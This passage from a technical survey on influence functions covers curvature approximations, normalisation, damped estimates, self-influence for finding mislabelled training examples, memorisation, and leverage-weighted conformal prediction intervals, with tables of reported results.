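| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A fifth of the passes gives about half of MAGIC's accuracy. This is useful for surveying hundreds of predictions, but MAGIC is the better choice for examining only a few.

### What better curvature buys

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more accurate Hessian gives better influence scores. They trained small tanh networks on 8-by-8 images of digits, so they could compute every approximation and retrain about 5,000 times per setting. The exact Hessian generally had the highest LDS, followed in order by the Gauss-Newton matrix, its separate layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

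The table shows each simplification's share of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for an eight-layer network. A negative share means that the LDS rose slightly with that simplification.

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to layer blocks | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | -2% | 30% | 9% |
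| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, residuals are large, so the Gauss-Newton matrix omits much of the Hessian. Later, ignoring the curvature between layers causes the largest error. Hong and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. Their measurements of curvature error support this better than their LDS results do, in which the eigenvalues never accounted for more than half of the lost accuracy. The differences between methods also narrowed as training approached convergence.

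In the ASTRA experiments, which used larger models, a more accurate solve also improved the LDS in almost every setting. The largest gain was on a ResNet-9 classifier, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging over several trained models. Part of that gain may come from the averaging, but averaging also helped more when the solve was accurate.

*Under the Influence* compared three approximations on language models by checking whether the top-ranked sentences contained the grammatical construction or fact that a query depended on. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest overall. On facts, K-FAC came close to the best method, TrackStar, which uses correlations between compressed gradients. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly improve the results, unlike in the digit experiments. The study used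 one training run per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### How normalisation changes a ranking

Some methods divide each gradient by its length before comparing gradients, which turns the score into a cosine similarity. Normalising the query gradient rescales all of a query's scores equally, so it does not change their ranking, but normalising the training gradients can change it a lot.

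In linear regression, the length of a training gradient after adjusting for curvature is $\sqrt{\nabla\ell_j^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j} = |r_j|\sqrt{h_j}$. Dividing by this length removes the residual's size but keeps its sign. The table shows the effect for the five-point prediction at $x = 6$.

| Input | Influence on prediction | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.064 | -0.25 |
| 2 | -0.024 | -0.43 |
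| 3 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.85 |
| 10 | -0.176 | -0.87 |

The point at 10 now ranks above the point at 4, and the point at 2 now ranks above the point at 1, even though the residual at 2 is only a quarter of the residual at 1. The normalised score measures how well a point's direction matches the query's and no longer estimates the effect of removing the point.

Normalisation keeps large gradients from dominating, but it can rank trivial examples highly. In *Under the Influence*, 22% of the top-ranked sentences for factual queries had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). The study attributes this to normalisation, which gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text. Comparing the rankings with and without normalisation shows which examples' ranks depend on it.

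### When a ranking is enough

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find training examples that make a language model less safe, so that they can be removed. Because these examples often look harmless, the method ranks them by how closely their gradients align with the gradients of unsafe responses. It starts from LoRIF, an influence method that stores compressed gradients, and drops the curvature correction because only a ranking is needed.

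They also computed gradients for only the last four transformer blocks and stored 64 numbers per layer for each example. This let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics cards. Removing the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe responses lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and worked better than filtering with a language model as judge.

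Curvature can matter even when only a ranking is needed, because it can change the order and even the sign of the scores, as in the five-point test. The better argument for leaving it out is that the filtered data produced safer models. The speed tests varied the projection size, number of blocks, text length and model size, but not the curvature correction, so the correction might still have improved the ranking.

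### What a damped estimate measures

Most large networks stop training before they reach a minimum, and most influence estimates use damping. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify five differences between such an estimate and the result of retraining from scratch without a point:

1. **Warm start.** Retraining from the current parameters can lead to a different solution from retraining from the initial ones.
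2. **Proximity.** Damping penalises movement away from the current parameters.
3. **Non-convergence.** Retraining an unfinished network also continues its training, which changes it even if we remove nothing.
4. **Linearisation.** The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. **Solver error.** The solver only approximates the inverse.

In their neural networks, the first three differences were much larger than the last two. The first three are not errors of calculation, since they come from comparing the estimate with the wrong kind of retraining. Bae and colleagues therefore define a more suitable target, the proximal Bregman response function. For current parameters $\theta^s$ and a removed point $j$, it is the $\theta$ that minimises

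$$\sum_i D_i\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta^s)\big) - \ell_j(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a prediction has moved from its current value. For squared error it is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions. The first term therefore works like a training loss with the network's own predictions as labels, so the current parameters minimize it even if training stopped early. The second term raises the loss on the removed point, and the third keeps the parameters close to their current values.

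At $\theta^s$, the first term has zero gradient, and its Hessian is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. Linearising the response gives a parameter change of $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_j$, which is the damped influence estimate. The estimate therefore approximates the effect of partly unlearning one point while keeping the network's other predictions nearly the same.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random points, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows the correlation between the estimated changes in test loss and three kinds of measured change.

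| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from current parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | -0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | -0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | -0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | -0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates correlate strongly with the last column but only weakly with retraining from scratch. Twenty points are too few to give precise correlations, and for LeNet the rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response was only 0.52, but the overall difference is large. The effect of a single point is also hard to detect because training runs differ in other ways. ASTRA's higher agreement with retraining came from removing half the data at a time and averaging over runs.

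More damping makes the linear approximation more accurate and the solve easier, but the quantity being estimated then differs more from the effect of ordinary retraining. Grosse and colleagues also checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response, and they warn that it probably misses large reorganisations of a network during training. A high score is therefore good evidence that the current network depends on an example, but weak evidence that a network trained without it would behave differently.

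### Choosing a method

For a small network, we can form the curvature matrix directly. With 5,000 parameters, it takes up 100 megabytes. We use the exact Hessian if it is positive definite and the training gradient is close to zero. Otherwise, we use a damped Gauss-Newton matrix and check how the ranking changes with the damping. To estimate the effect of removing points, we add the leverage correction or take a Newton step.

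For a large classifier, the choice of method depends on the purpose. For screening the whole training set, TracIn is suitable if there are checkpoints from the middle of training, and TRAK is suitable if there are many predictions to explain. For explaining a few predictions more carefully, a good approach is to fit EK-FAC and refine its answer with ASTRA, especially if the network has convolutional layers. MAGIC can predict how a particular training run would have turned out with different data, but it needs smooth training and a record of the random seeds and data order.

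For a language model, the choice of method depends on the stage of training being studied. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples may be small enough for MAGIC, or for SPELL if there are hundreds of queries. Compressed gradient similarity needs little enough compute to filter a million examples, and training on the filtered data shows whether it worked. EK-FAC on a filtered set of candidates is suitable for tracing a few outputs back to pretraining text, but the top passages should be compared with and without normalisation before they are interpreted.

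## Flagging mislabelled and atypical training examples

A model has to bend to fit a wrong label, because the other training points pull its prediction elsewhere. Self-influence estimates how much a training point affects its own loss:

$$\nabla\ell_i^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

A large score means that, to first order, removing the point would raise its own loss a lot. For half the squared error, the loss gradient is $-r_i g_i$, so self-influence is

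$$r_i^2\,g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i = r_i^2\,h_i,$$

the squared residual times the leverage. Up to a constant, this is Cook's distance without the correction $1/(1-h_i)^2$ for removing the point entirely.

For a two-class classifier with logistic loss, the same substitution gives

$$\frac{1-c_i}{c_i}\,h_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label and $h_i$ is the weighted leverage. In TracIn, the checkpoint method of Garima and colleagues, there is no Hessian. A point's self-influence is then the squared length of its loss gradient, multiplied by the step size and added up over the saved checkpoints.

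### Matching the score to the fault

| Score | Faults it finds | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Unusual inputs, such as a corrupted image or a value in the wrong units | Wrong labels on ordinary inputs |
| Loss or residual | Wrong labels on ordinary inputs | Unusual inputs that the model fits well, and wrong labels that it has memorised |
| Self-influence | Unusual inputs with badly fitted labels | Unusual inputs that the model fits well, and wrong labels that it has memorised |

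The five-point example shows how self-influence can go wrong. The last column gives the exact rise in each point's loss when we remove the point and refit the line.

| Input | Residual | Leverage | Self-influence | Rise in loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.8 | 0.38 | 0.243 | 0.51 |
| 2 | -0.2 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.28 |
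| 10 | -0.4 | 0.92 | 0.147 | 12.42 |

Only the point at 10 breaks the pattern, but it ranks third by self-influence. The line passes so close to it that its small residual outweighs its high leverage.

### Labels that the model has memorised

Suppose a label differs by $e$ from the prediction of a model fitted without that point. By the deletion formula, the point's residual in the full fit is $(1-h_i)e$, so its self-influence is

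$$h_i(1-h_i)^2e^2.$$

This rises with leverage up to $h_i = 1/3$ and then falls to zero. The table shows the same label error, $e = 5$, at points with different leverages.

| Leverage | Residual | Self-influence | Rise in loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.50 | 2.03 | 2.4 |
| 0.33 | 3.33 | 3.70 | 6.9 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 9.4 |
| 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 12.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 12.5 |

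Classifiers behave the same way. If a network has memorised a wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.999, the point's self-influence can't exceed 0.001, even with a leverage of 1. A correctly labelled but ambiguous image whose label gets a probability of 0.6, with a leverage of 0.05, scores 0.033 and ranks far above the mislabelled point.

Earlier checkpoints help detect mislabelled examples because networks tend to learn the common pattern before the exceptions. Partway through training, the network still predicts the right class for many mislabelled images, so the residuals against their recorded labels are large. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes several detection methods that rely on this learning order.

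Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from the stretch of training where the loss is falling steadily, rather than from the very start, when it fluctuates. Using several checkpoints is better than using one. In their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th ranked more mislabelled trucks there.

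If no checkpoints were saved, we can use cross-validation instead, though this requires training five models. We split the data into five parts, train each model on four of them, and score every point with the model that never saw it. That model can't have memorised the point's label, so the score reflects $e$ instead of the shrunken residual.

### From scores to corrected labels

A full check of a training set has seven steps:

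1. Train the model and save several checkpoints while the loss is falling.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every training point's self-influence, loss and gradient length, and average each score over the checkpoints.
3. Rank the points by each score.
4. Compare the tops of the three lists. If they are nearly the same, use the loss, which needs no gradients.
5. Mix the top-ranked points with a random sample, and ask someone to label them all without seeing the recorded labels or the scores.
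6. Correct the labels that are wrong and keep the points that are right, however high they scored.
7. Retrain, and measure accuracy on test labels that someone has checked.

The random sample in step 5 gives an estimate of the overall error rate, and so of how many errors the ranking missed. Hiding the recorded labels matters because a reviewer who knows that a label is suspect may be too quick to change it.

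People often skip step 4. Zhu and Cangelosi prefer self-influence to the size of the loss because self-influence has a firmer theoretical basis. That is a reason to try it, but it doesn't show that self-influence finds more errors than the loss does.

### How many points to review

Hoaglin and Welsch's rule, which flags any point with leverage above $2p/n$, works for a data set of ten wood beams but not for a large one. Suppose 100,000 training points are all correct and their inputs come from a normal distribution. With one input and an intercept, the rule flags about 8,300 points. With 99 independent inputs and an intercept, it almost certainly flags none, because the leverages are much closer to their average. For damped gradient leverage, $p$ becomes the effective number of parameters. Once this exceeds $n/2$, the cutoff is above 1, so the rule can't flag anything.

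A review budget is more practical. We decide how many points someone can check, take that many from the top of the ranking, and work down in batches. When a batch contains no more errors than the random sample, the ranking is no longer helping us find them.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Take 100,000 labels with 1% errors, and a detector that flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones:

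- It flags 800 of the 1,000 wrong labels.
- It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 correct labels.
- Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged points, or 14%, are errors.

The flagged set is still useful to a reviewer, who would find only about 58 errors in 5,750 labels chosen at random. It is much less useful for automatic deletion, which would discard six correct points for every error. For half of the flagged points to be errors, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

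The same detector looks far better in an experiment where 20% of the labels are wrong, because 80% of the points it flags are then errors. Most of the tests below use error rates of 10% or 20%, so a much smaller share of the flagged points would be errors in a cleaner data set.

One way to set a threshold is to mislabel some training points deliberately. George and colleagues describe a method by Pleiss and colleagues that moves a random subset of the training points into an invented extra class and records their scores. It then flags other points with similar scores as possibly mislabelled. The method assumes that real errors resemble the deliberate ones, which is doubtful when annotators confuse two similar classes.

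### Tests with planted errors

In 2020, Garima and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after changing the labels of 10% of the images. They gave each of these images the wrong class that a model trained on the correct labels had scored highest, which imitates human mistakes better than a random class does. TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points placed fewer than half there. Correcting the labels found by TracIn also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

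About 40% of the images in that first fifth were mislabelled. If only 1% of all the labels had been wrong, the figure would have been about 6% at the same detection and false alarm rates.

The comparison also favoured TracIn, because TracIn used checkpoints from throughout training, while the influence functions used only the last layer of the finished network. By the end of training, the network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong ones. The result is therefore good evidence for using earlier checkpoints, but weak evidence against using the Hessian.

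The gap was smaller in a later test on handwritten digits. *f-INE* (2025) introduced a method that accounts for randomness in training and tested it on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong. On average, the method found 3.83% more of the errors than influence functions did and 13.85% more than TRAK, but only 0.05% more than TracIn.

Influence functions did much worse in a test by Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, gave 20% of them random classes and trained a ResNet-18 network for 100 epochs (passes through the data). A reviewer checking the images in order of self-influence would have had to check 75% of them to find 80% of the errors, compared with 80% of them in random order.

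One method takes a few gradient steps from the trained network and scores each training point by how much its loss changes. It needs only forward passes for each point, which take much less time and memory than gradients. The first 300 images in its ranking contained over 80% of all the label errors. If some of the randomly assigned classes matched the original ones, about 360 labels were wrong, so nearly all of those 300 images must have been mislabelled.

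Ko and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that self-influence amounts to the size of a point's gradient, which can be smaller for a mislabelled point than for a correct one. The formula for memorised labels implies the same thing, and a large network trained for 100 epochs on 2,000 images has probably memorised them all. Inaccurate results from the iterative solver may also have contributed. In the same paper, they used influence functions to find exact copies of test images in the training data, and running the solver for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 cut the detection rate from 45% to zero.

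The choice of parameters also affects the ranking. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) give each layer or other group of parameters its own weight. They treat the training points that score highest for a query as provisional answers, then adjust the weights to make those points stand out more from the rest. Learning the weights requires no examples of wrong labels and usually takes less than a minute.

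They tested the weights on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 10% of the labels wrong, ranking the images by normalised self-influence. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one (50% for guessing).

| Network | Method | AUC without weights | AUC with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 54.4% | 61.5% |
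| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 71.3% | 83.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 80.1% | 83.5% |

The weights helped in every case, but the choice of network made a bigger difference. The lowest figure for ViT-B/16, a transformer, is above the highest for ResNet-18. Unweighted TracIn was barely better than guessing on ResNet-18, though it did much better on CIFAR-10.

### Using errors on a test set

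Self-influence needs no data beyond the training set. If we have test images with reliable labels, we can instead look for training points that make the model misclassify them. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) scores each training image by its average influence on the loss of all misclassified test images.

The first experiment used a small network trained to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, after 20% of the 9s were relabelled as 4s. At a suitable threshold, the score flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones, so about 96% of the flagged images were errors. At the same rates, about 69% of flagged images would be errors in a data set where only 1% of the labels were wrong.

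In the second test, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the CheXpert data set. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of the positive cases as negative. Mislabelled images again tended to score higher, but many correctly labelled ones scored just as high. The ten most harmful training images for one misclassified digit all had wrong labels, compared with only three of the ten for one misclassified X-ray. Some of the other seven were scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

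The X-rays are harder to classify than the digits, but the method also changed. The researchers approximated the Hessian of the whole network by its diagonal for the digits, but used the full Hessian of the last layer alone for the X-rays. The study therefore can't separate the effect of harder images from that of a cruder score.

### A benchmark with realistic errors

Researchers usually plant label errors at random to test detection methods, but real errors are rarely random. George and colleagues compared ten methods, including self-influence and TracIn, on 19 text and tabular data sets. In one version, they gave 30% of the points a random class. In the other, they labelled the points using imperfect rules, such as a keyword that usually indicates spam, and between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. They trained about three million models, using linear models and boosted decision trees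 instead of deep networks.

No method was clearly best, because the results overlapped heavily and the top method varied between data sets. AGRA, which did well fairly consistently, compares the direction of a point's loss gradient with the average direction for a batch of other points. A point whose gradient opposes that average is suspect.

Success on random errors did not predict success on errors produced by labelling rules, which makes most of the tests above less reliable guides to real data. Rule-based errors are harder to find because they form their own patterns, which a model can learn just as it learns the correct pattern.

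Reviewing suspicious points improved models more reliably than filtering them out automatically. On most data sets, correcting the 10% of points with the most suspicious scores produced a better final model than correcting a random 10%. Deleting suspicious points usually helped only if the researchers chose the threshold using correctly labelled validation data. When the validation labels were as noisy as the training labels, the best threshold usually appeared to be no deletion, because a model that reproduces the errors does well on such data. George and colleagues reasonably question why anyone with clean labels would use them to choose a threshold instead of training the model on them.

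### Stability and natural errors in language data

A ranking is hard to act on if it changes whenever we retrain the model. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) trained language models twice, changing the batch size, data order and, where possible, starting weights between runs, and compared the resulting self-influence rankings.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, the two lists of the top 10% shared 78% to 88% of their examples, depending on the method and the layers. On Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of translations from the web, they shared 41% to 65%. Earlier work on influence between different points found an overlap of at most 33%. Self-influence therefore seems considerably more stable than influence in general.

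Changing the model made a larger difference. The top 10% of examples overlapped by 68% between a 220-million-parameter version and a 770-million-parameter version when the scores came from the first layers, but by only 42% when they came from the last. The last layers had given the most stable results between runs of the same model. It is therefore safest to compute the scores with the architecture that will use the cleaned data.

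Errors can still rank too low to be caught, even when the scores are stable. Bejan and colleagues shuffled 10% of the labels in Natural Questions and checked where those examples ranked. With scores computed from the last layers, the top 20% of the ranking contained only 29% of them, little better than chance, but the top 30% contained 94%. Most of them ranked below other unusual examples, so a reviewer who stopped at the top 20% would have missed them.

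Natural errors were even harder to find. The data set includes 205 expert-checked examples, and none of those with wrong labels ranked in the top 20%. Most were in the middle or at the bottom. If the error rate among the checked examples was about 16%, as in the whole data set, only about 33 had errors, including some with errors in the input. The sample is small, but this is one of the few tests of self-influence on natural errors.

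A likely reason is that natural errors resemble each other. If annotators often make the same mistake, the model can fit each wrong label by learning from the others like it. Duplicates mask each other's influence in the same way. Self-influence is therefore better suited to finding isolated mistakes than systematic ones.

### Rare but correct examples

The main objection to cleaning data with these scores is that rare correct examples also score highly. The only photograph of an unusual dog breed in a dataset has no similar images to support its label, so the model must memorise it as it would a wrong label. For example, the records of four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data were highly influential but correct.

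Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, argue that memorising such examples is necessary for high accuracy. Their theory treats a data set as a mixture of subgroups, many of which appear only once or twice. A model can't do well on a subgroup unless it has seen an example of it, but from the training data alone, a single example of a rare subgroup can look exactly like an error. A model that learns the rare subgroups therefore has to memorise some errors as well.

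To test this, they measured self-influence by retraining instead of estimating it from gradients. They defined the memorisation of a training point as

$$\Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \text{ when trained with it}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \text{ when trained without it}],$$

where "correct" means that the model predicts the recorded label. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 2,000 models on random subsets containing 70% of the ImageNet images. For each image, they then compared the models that had seen it with those that had not. This avoids the problem of vanishing gradients, because a memorised label gets a high score however well the final model fits it.

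About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. These high-scoring images looked like a mixture of atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled images. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, while removing a random 32% of images lowered it by about 2.6%. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though some were mislabelled.

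Feldman and Zhang also found that accuracy on each of 1,462 ImageNet test images (2.9% of the test set) depended noticeably on a memorised training image of the same class. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect of that size. In most cases the two images were visibly similar. This is strong evidence that single unusual examples can be useful, though only for a small part of the test set.

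They also tried to save computation by retraining only the last layer, using features the network had learned from all the data. This failed completely to detect memorised examples on CIFAR-100, the only data set on which they tried it. The earlier layers had already memorised the images, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference. A low last-layer score from a trained network is therefore poor evidence that a label is correct.

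### What happens when flagged points are deleted

Deletion experiments give mixed results, as we would expect from this argument. Bejan and colleagues removed the examples with the highest self-influence and retrained. The table shows F1, a measure of answer correctness, for the question-answering tasks and BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation, for Paracrawl. Higher scores are better for both.

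| Training data | Test data | Share kept | Score with all data | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 90% | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 90% | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 95% | 20.6 | 23.5 |
| Paracrawl | News translations | 10% | 21.4 | 30.5 |

Deleting training examples hurt performance when the training data were fairly clean and the test questions came from the same source. On TriviaQA, a carefully written set of quiz questions, removing even 2% of the data lowered the score slightly. These losses are convincing because the researchers reported the best result over several choices of layers, which favours deletion. On Paracrawl, where they judged more than 90% of the data to be noise, deleting most of it improved performance greatly.

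Cleaning the Natural Questions training data improved models' scores on TriviaQA. Bejan and colleagues suggest this is because a data set's systematic errors also appear in its own test set, so a model that learns them scores better there but worse elsewhere. If so, a test set from the same source can understate the benefit of cleaning.

They also tried keeping all the examples and changing how often the model trained on them. They grouped the training data by self-influence and let an algorithm adjust how often the model trained on each group, based on how much it was learning. This raised the F1 score on Natural Questions from 64.0 to 64.3. On Paracrawl, the BLEU score rose to 31.4, from 30.5 with the best fixed cutoff. These gains are small, but the method never has to discard a rare example permanently.

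Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, compared several scores for choosing which training points to delete. They trained the language model BERT on two data sets with planted label errors: Snippets (web search results in eight categories) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews). Some errors were random, some always swapped one class for another particular class, and some were concentrated among similar examples. For each score, they removed the 20% of training points ranked most suspicious.

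The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The influence and TracIn scores here compare each training point with a reference set, so they are not self-influence scores. Confidence is the probability the model gives the recorded label, which produces the same ranking as the loss. The similarity method checks whether a training point has the same label as the most similar points among 1,000 validation examples.

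| Data and errors | No removal | Influence | TracIn | Confidence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, random | 88.6 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Snippets, class swaps | 82.5 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 87.4 | 85.0 |
| Snippets, concentrated | 79.4 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| IMDB, random | 89.9 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| IMDB, class swaps | 89.4 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| IMDB, concentrated | 86.0 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 87.8 |

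On Snippets, removing points by influence or TracIn lowered accuracy or left it almost unchanged. Plain confidence matched or beat influence in four of the six rows, by a large margin in two, and takes far less computation. Of the four methods, only the similarity method helped in every row.

Dang and colleagues suggest that removing random errors hurts because they can act as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that correct examples were removed too. At most 20% of the labels were corrupted, so removing 20% of the points would discard correct ones unless the ranking was perfect. Losing correct examples matters more for Snippets because it has only about 8,000 training examples.

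Small classes are especially at risk from filtering. In most of the benchmark by George and colleagues, it left the classes less balanced, because examples from a small class are harder to predict and so look more suspicious. Ranking and filtering each class separately, a possible remedy, made no consistent difference to the final model's loss. But that loss is averaged over all the test data, so it could hide a serious decline in a rare class. Measuring accuracy for each class before and after cleaning would help detect such a decline.

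When there are too many flagged points to review, their influence on trusted test data can help decide which ones to check first. A rare but correct example should lower the loss on similar test points, as in the matched ImageNet pairs, while a mislabelled one is more likely to raise it, as the relabelled 9s did. Points with high self-influence that also harm trusted test predictions are therefore the best candidates for review. This check can't show whether a point is mislabelled if the test set contains nothing like it, which is often the case for the rarest examples, so a person still needs to review those.

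## Flagging unusual inputs when the model is in use

A model in use receives inputs without labels, so there are no residuals or losses to check. Leverage needs no label. For a new input $x$ with output gradient $g(x)$, damped gradient leverage is

$$h_\lambda(x) = g(x)^\top(J^\top J + \lambda I)^{-1}g(x),$$

where the rows of $J$ are still the gradients at the training points.

A new input was not used to fit the model, so its leverage can exceed 1. For the five-point line, the leverage at $x$ is $0.2 + (x-4)^2/50$, which is 0.28 at $x = 6$ and 5.32 at $x = 20$. Adding an input with leverage $h$ to the training data would change its leverage to $h/(1+h)$, which is 0.84 for $x = 20$.

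### Leverage as the variance of a prediction

Suppose the linearised model is correct and each training label is the true value plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Without damping, the noise $\varepsilon$ moves the fitted parameters by $(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top\varepsilon$, which moves the prediction at $x$ by $g(x)^\top$ times that. The variance of the prediction is therefore

$$\sigma^2\, g(x)^\top(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top J\,(J^\top J)^{-1}g(x) = \sigma^2 h(x).$$

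In the five-point example, the prediction has a standard deviation of $0.53\sigma$ at $x=6$ and $2.3\sigma$ at $x=20$. A new label is also noisy, so its distance from the prediction has variance $\sigma^2(1+h(x))$. A training residual has variance $\sigma^2(1-h_i)$, where the leverage is subtracted instead of added. Fadnavis warns that estimating the size of future errors from training residuals will therefore underestimate them most at high leverage.

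With damping, $\sigma^2 h_\lambda(x)$ is the variance caused by label noise plus the average squared bias from shrinking the parameters. The average is over true parameters drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$.

### The linearised Laplace approximation

Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula. The Laplace approximation describes uncertainty about a network's weights with a Gaussian that is centred on the trained weights and has the inverse Hessian as its covariance. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) traces the approximation's use in neural networks to David MacKay in the early 1990s.

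MacKay made two further approximations, described in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024). He linearised the network around its trained weights, which makes the distribution of each prediction Gaussian, and he replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. For squared error, the mean is then the network's own prediction and the variance is $\sigma^2h_\lambda(x)$, where $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that this procedure is exact inference in a Bayesian linear regression.

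Linearising also seems to help in practice. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could flag images of house numbers as unfamiliar. The linearised model separated the house numbers from the photographs better than the original network did with weights sampled from the same Gaussian.

The weak point is the choice of $\lambda$. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the assumed prior strongly affects the variance and that there is no way to choose it in advance. This is less of a problem for an alarm than for an error bar, because an alarm requires only a useful ranking of inputs, not the right scale, though $\lambda$ can change the ranking too.

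### Using only the last layer

The full matrix is usually too large to store, so last-layer leverage is commonly used instead, which replaces $g(x)$ with the activations entering the last layer (the features). *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* (2024) justifies this substitution using the theory of linearised training and reports uncertainties competitive with established methods on standard benchmarks.

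Last-layer leverage can miss a dependence on weights in earlier layers. Fadnavis states that it still correlates well with full gradient leverage in networks with more parameters than training points, but the experiment cited for this computes only last-layer leverage, so it doesn't test the claim.

### Prediction intervals that widen with leverage

Conformal prediction turns any model's past errors into prediction intervals. The usual version trains the model on one part of the data and measures its absolute errors on another part, the calibration set. For 90% intervals and $n$ calibration points, it ranks the errors from smallest to largest, takes the one at rank $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$, and uses it as the margin on either side of every prediction, so all the intervals have the same width.

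Fadnavis's leverage-weighted version changes two steps:

1. Divide each calibration error by $\sqrt{1+h(x_i)}$ before ranking, and call the selected value $q$.
2. For a new input, use the interval $f(x) \pm q\sqrt{1+h(x)}$.

If $q = 2$, the margin is 2.1 at a leverage of 0.1 and 4 at a leverage of 3.

The intervals contain the new label with probability at least 90% if the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new point's scaled error is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ errors. This guarantee requires no other assumptions about the model or the noise, and it holds even if the leverages are wrong. In one test, Fadnavis used crude approximations of the leverages, whose rank correlation with the exact values was only 0.2 to 0.7, and coverage stayed at 90%. Correct coverage therefore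 does not show that the leverages are informative.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs. If 1% of inputs are highly unusual, the intervals could miss the true value for every one of them and still cover 90% overall. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the calibration set, the guarantee no longer applies.

A better test of leverage is whether it makes coverage more even. The table compares constant-width intervals with weighted ones. The gap is the percentage-point difference in coverage between low-leverage and high-leverage inputs. The neural network uses last-layer leverage, and the linear regressions use ordinary leverage.

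| Data and model | Coverage, constant / weighted | Average width, constant / weighted | Gap, constant / weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sine curves, neural network | 88.9% / 88.9% | 3.96 / 3.97 | 5.1 / 2.9 |
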